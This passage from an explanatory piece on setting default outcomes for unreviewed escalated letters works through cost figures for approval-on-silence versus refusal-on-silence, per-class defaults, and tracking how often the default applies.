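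Anyone waiting for the output should know the default in advance, as applicants do under the EU directive. For example, a colleague who has asked for a draft could see that it will arrive unapproved at 3 p.m. unless somebody reviews it first, and could then find a reviewer or plan to check it themselves.

### A day with one employee

Suppose one of the company's two employees is ill. The other can read 72 of the 125 unresolved letters, which leaves 53 undecided. Ten of these arrived late in the day and tell customers that tomorrow's appointment is cancelled. If the company withholds one of them, the customer makes a wasted trip, which costs the company $80 in compensation and goodwill (an invented figure). As before, withholding any other letter costs $20, and sending one of the 53 costs $32 on average.

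| Default | 43 ordinary letters | 10 cancellation letters | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval on silence for all | $1,376 | $320 | $1,696 |
| Refusal on silence for all | $860 | $800 | $1,660 |
| Refusal for ordinary letters, approval for cancellations | $860 | $320 | $1,180 |

Refusing every undecided letter costs almost the same as approving every one, and setting a separate default for each class of letter saves about $500 compared with either. If all 53 letters had been ordinary, refusing them by default would have cost $1,060 and approving them $1,696.

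The calculation assumes that undecided letters are as likely to be bad as the rest. They may be bad more often, because an employee short of time may put off the difficult ones. If 80% were bad, sending one would cost $40 on average. That would strengthen the case for withholding ordinary letters, but sending a cancellation would still cost half as much as withholding it.

For cancellations, a third default might be better than sending the rejected draft or sending nothing. The program could send a fixed message, with wording a person has approved in advance, that tells the customer the appointment is cancelled and gives a number to call. It would fill in the appointment time from the booking system.

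### Count how often the default applies

On that day, the default applied to 53 of 125 letters, or 42%. If all of them were ordinary, the average cost of an escalated letter would rise from $11.20 to $14.93 if silence counted as refusal, and to $20.02 if it counted as approval. At $20.02, it would be slightly cheaper for the company to withhold all 125 letters and pay nobody to read them. If silence counts as refusal, each letter the employee reads still saves money compared with withholding it.

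The program should therefore give these letters their own statuses, such as "withheld_by_default" and "sent_by_default", and report the count each day to the owner of that class. Experts should also read a sample of them, because the 64% comes from all unresolved letters and may not hold for those that nobody got to. If the default applies to more than, say, 5% of a class for three days in a row, the owner has to add reviewers, escalate fewer letters or accept the default as the company's actual policy.
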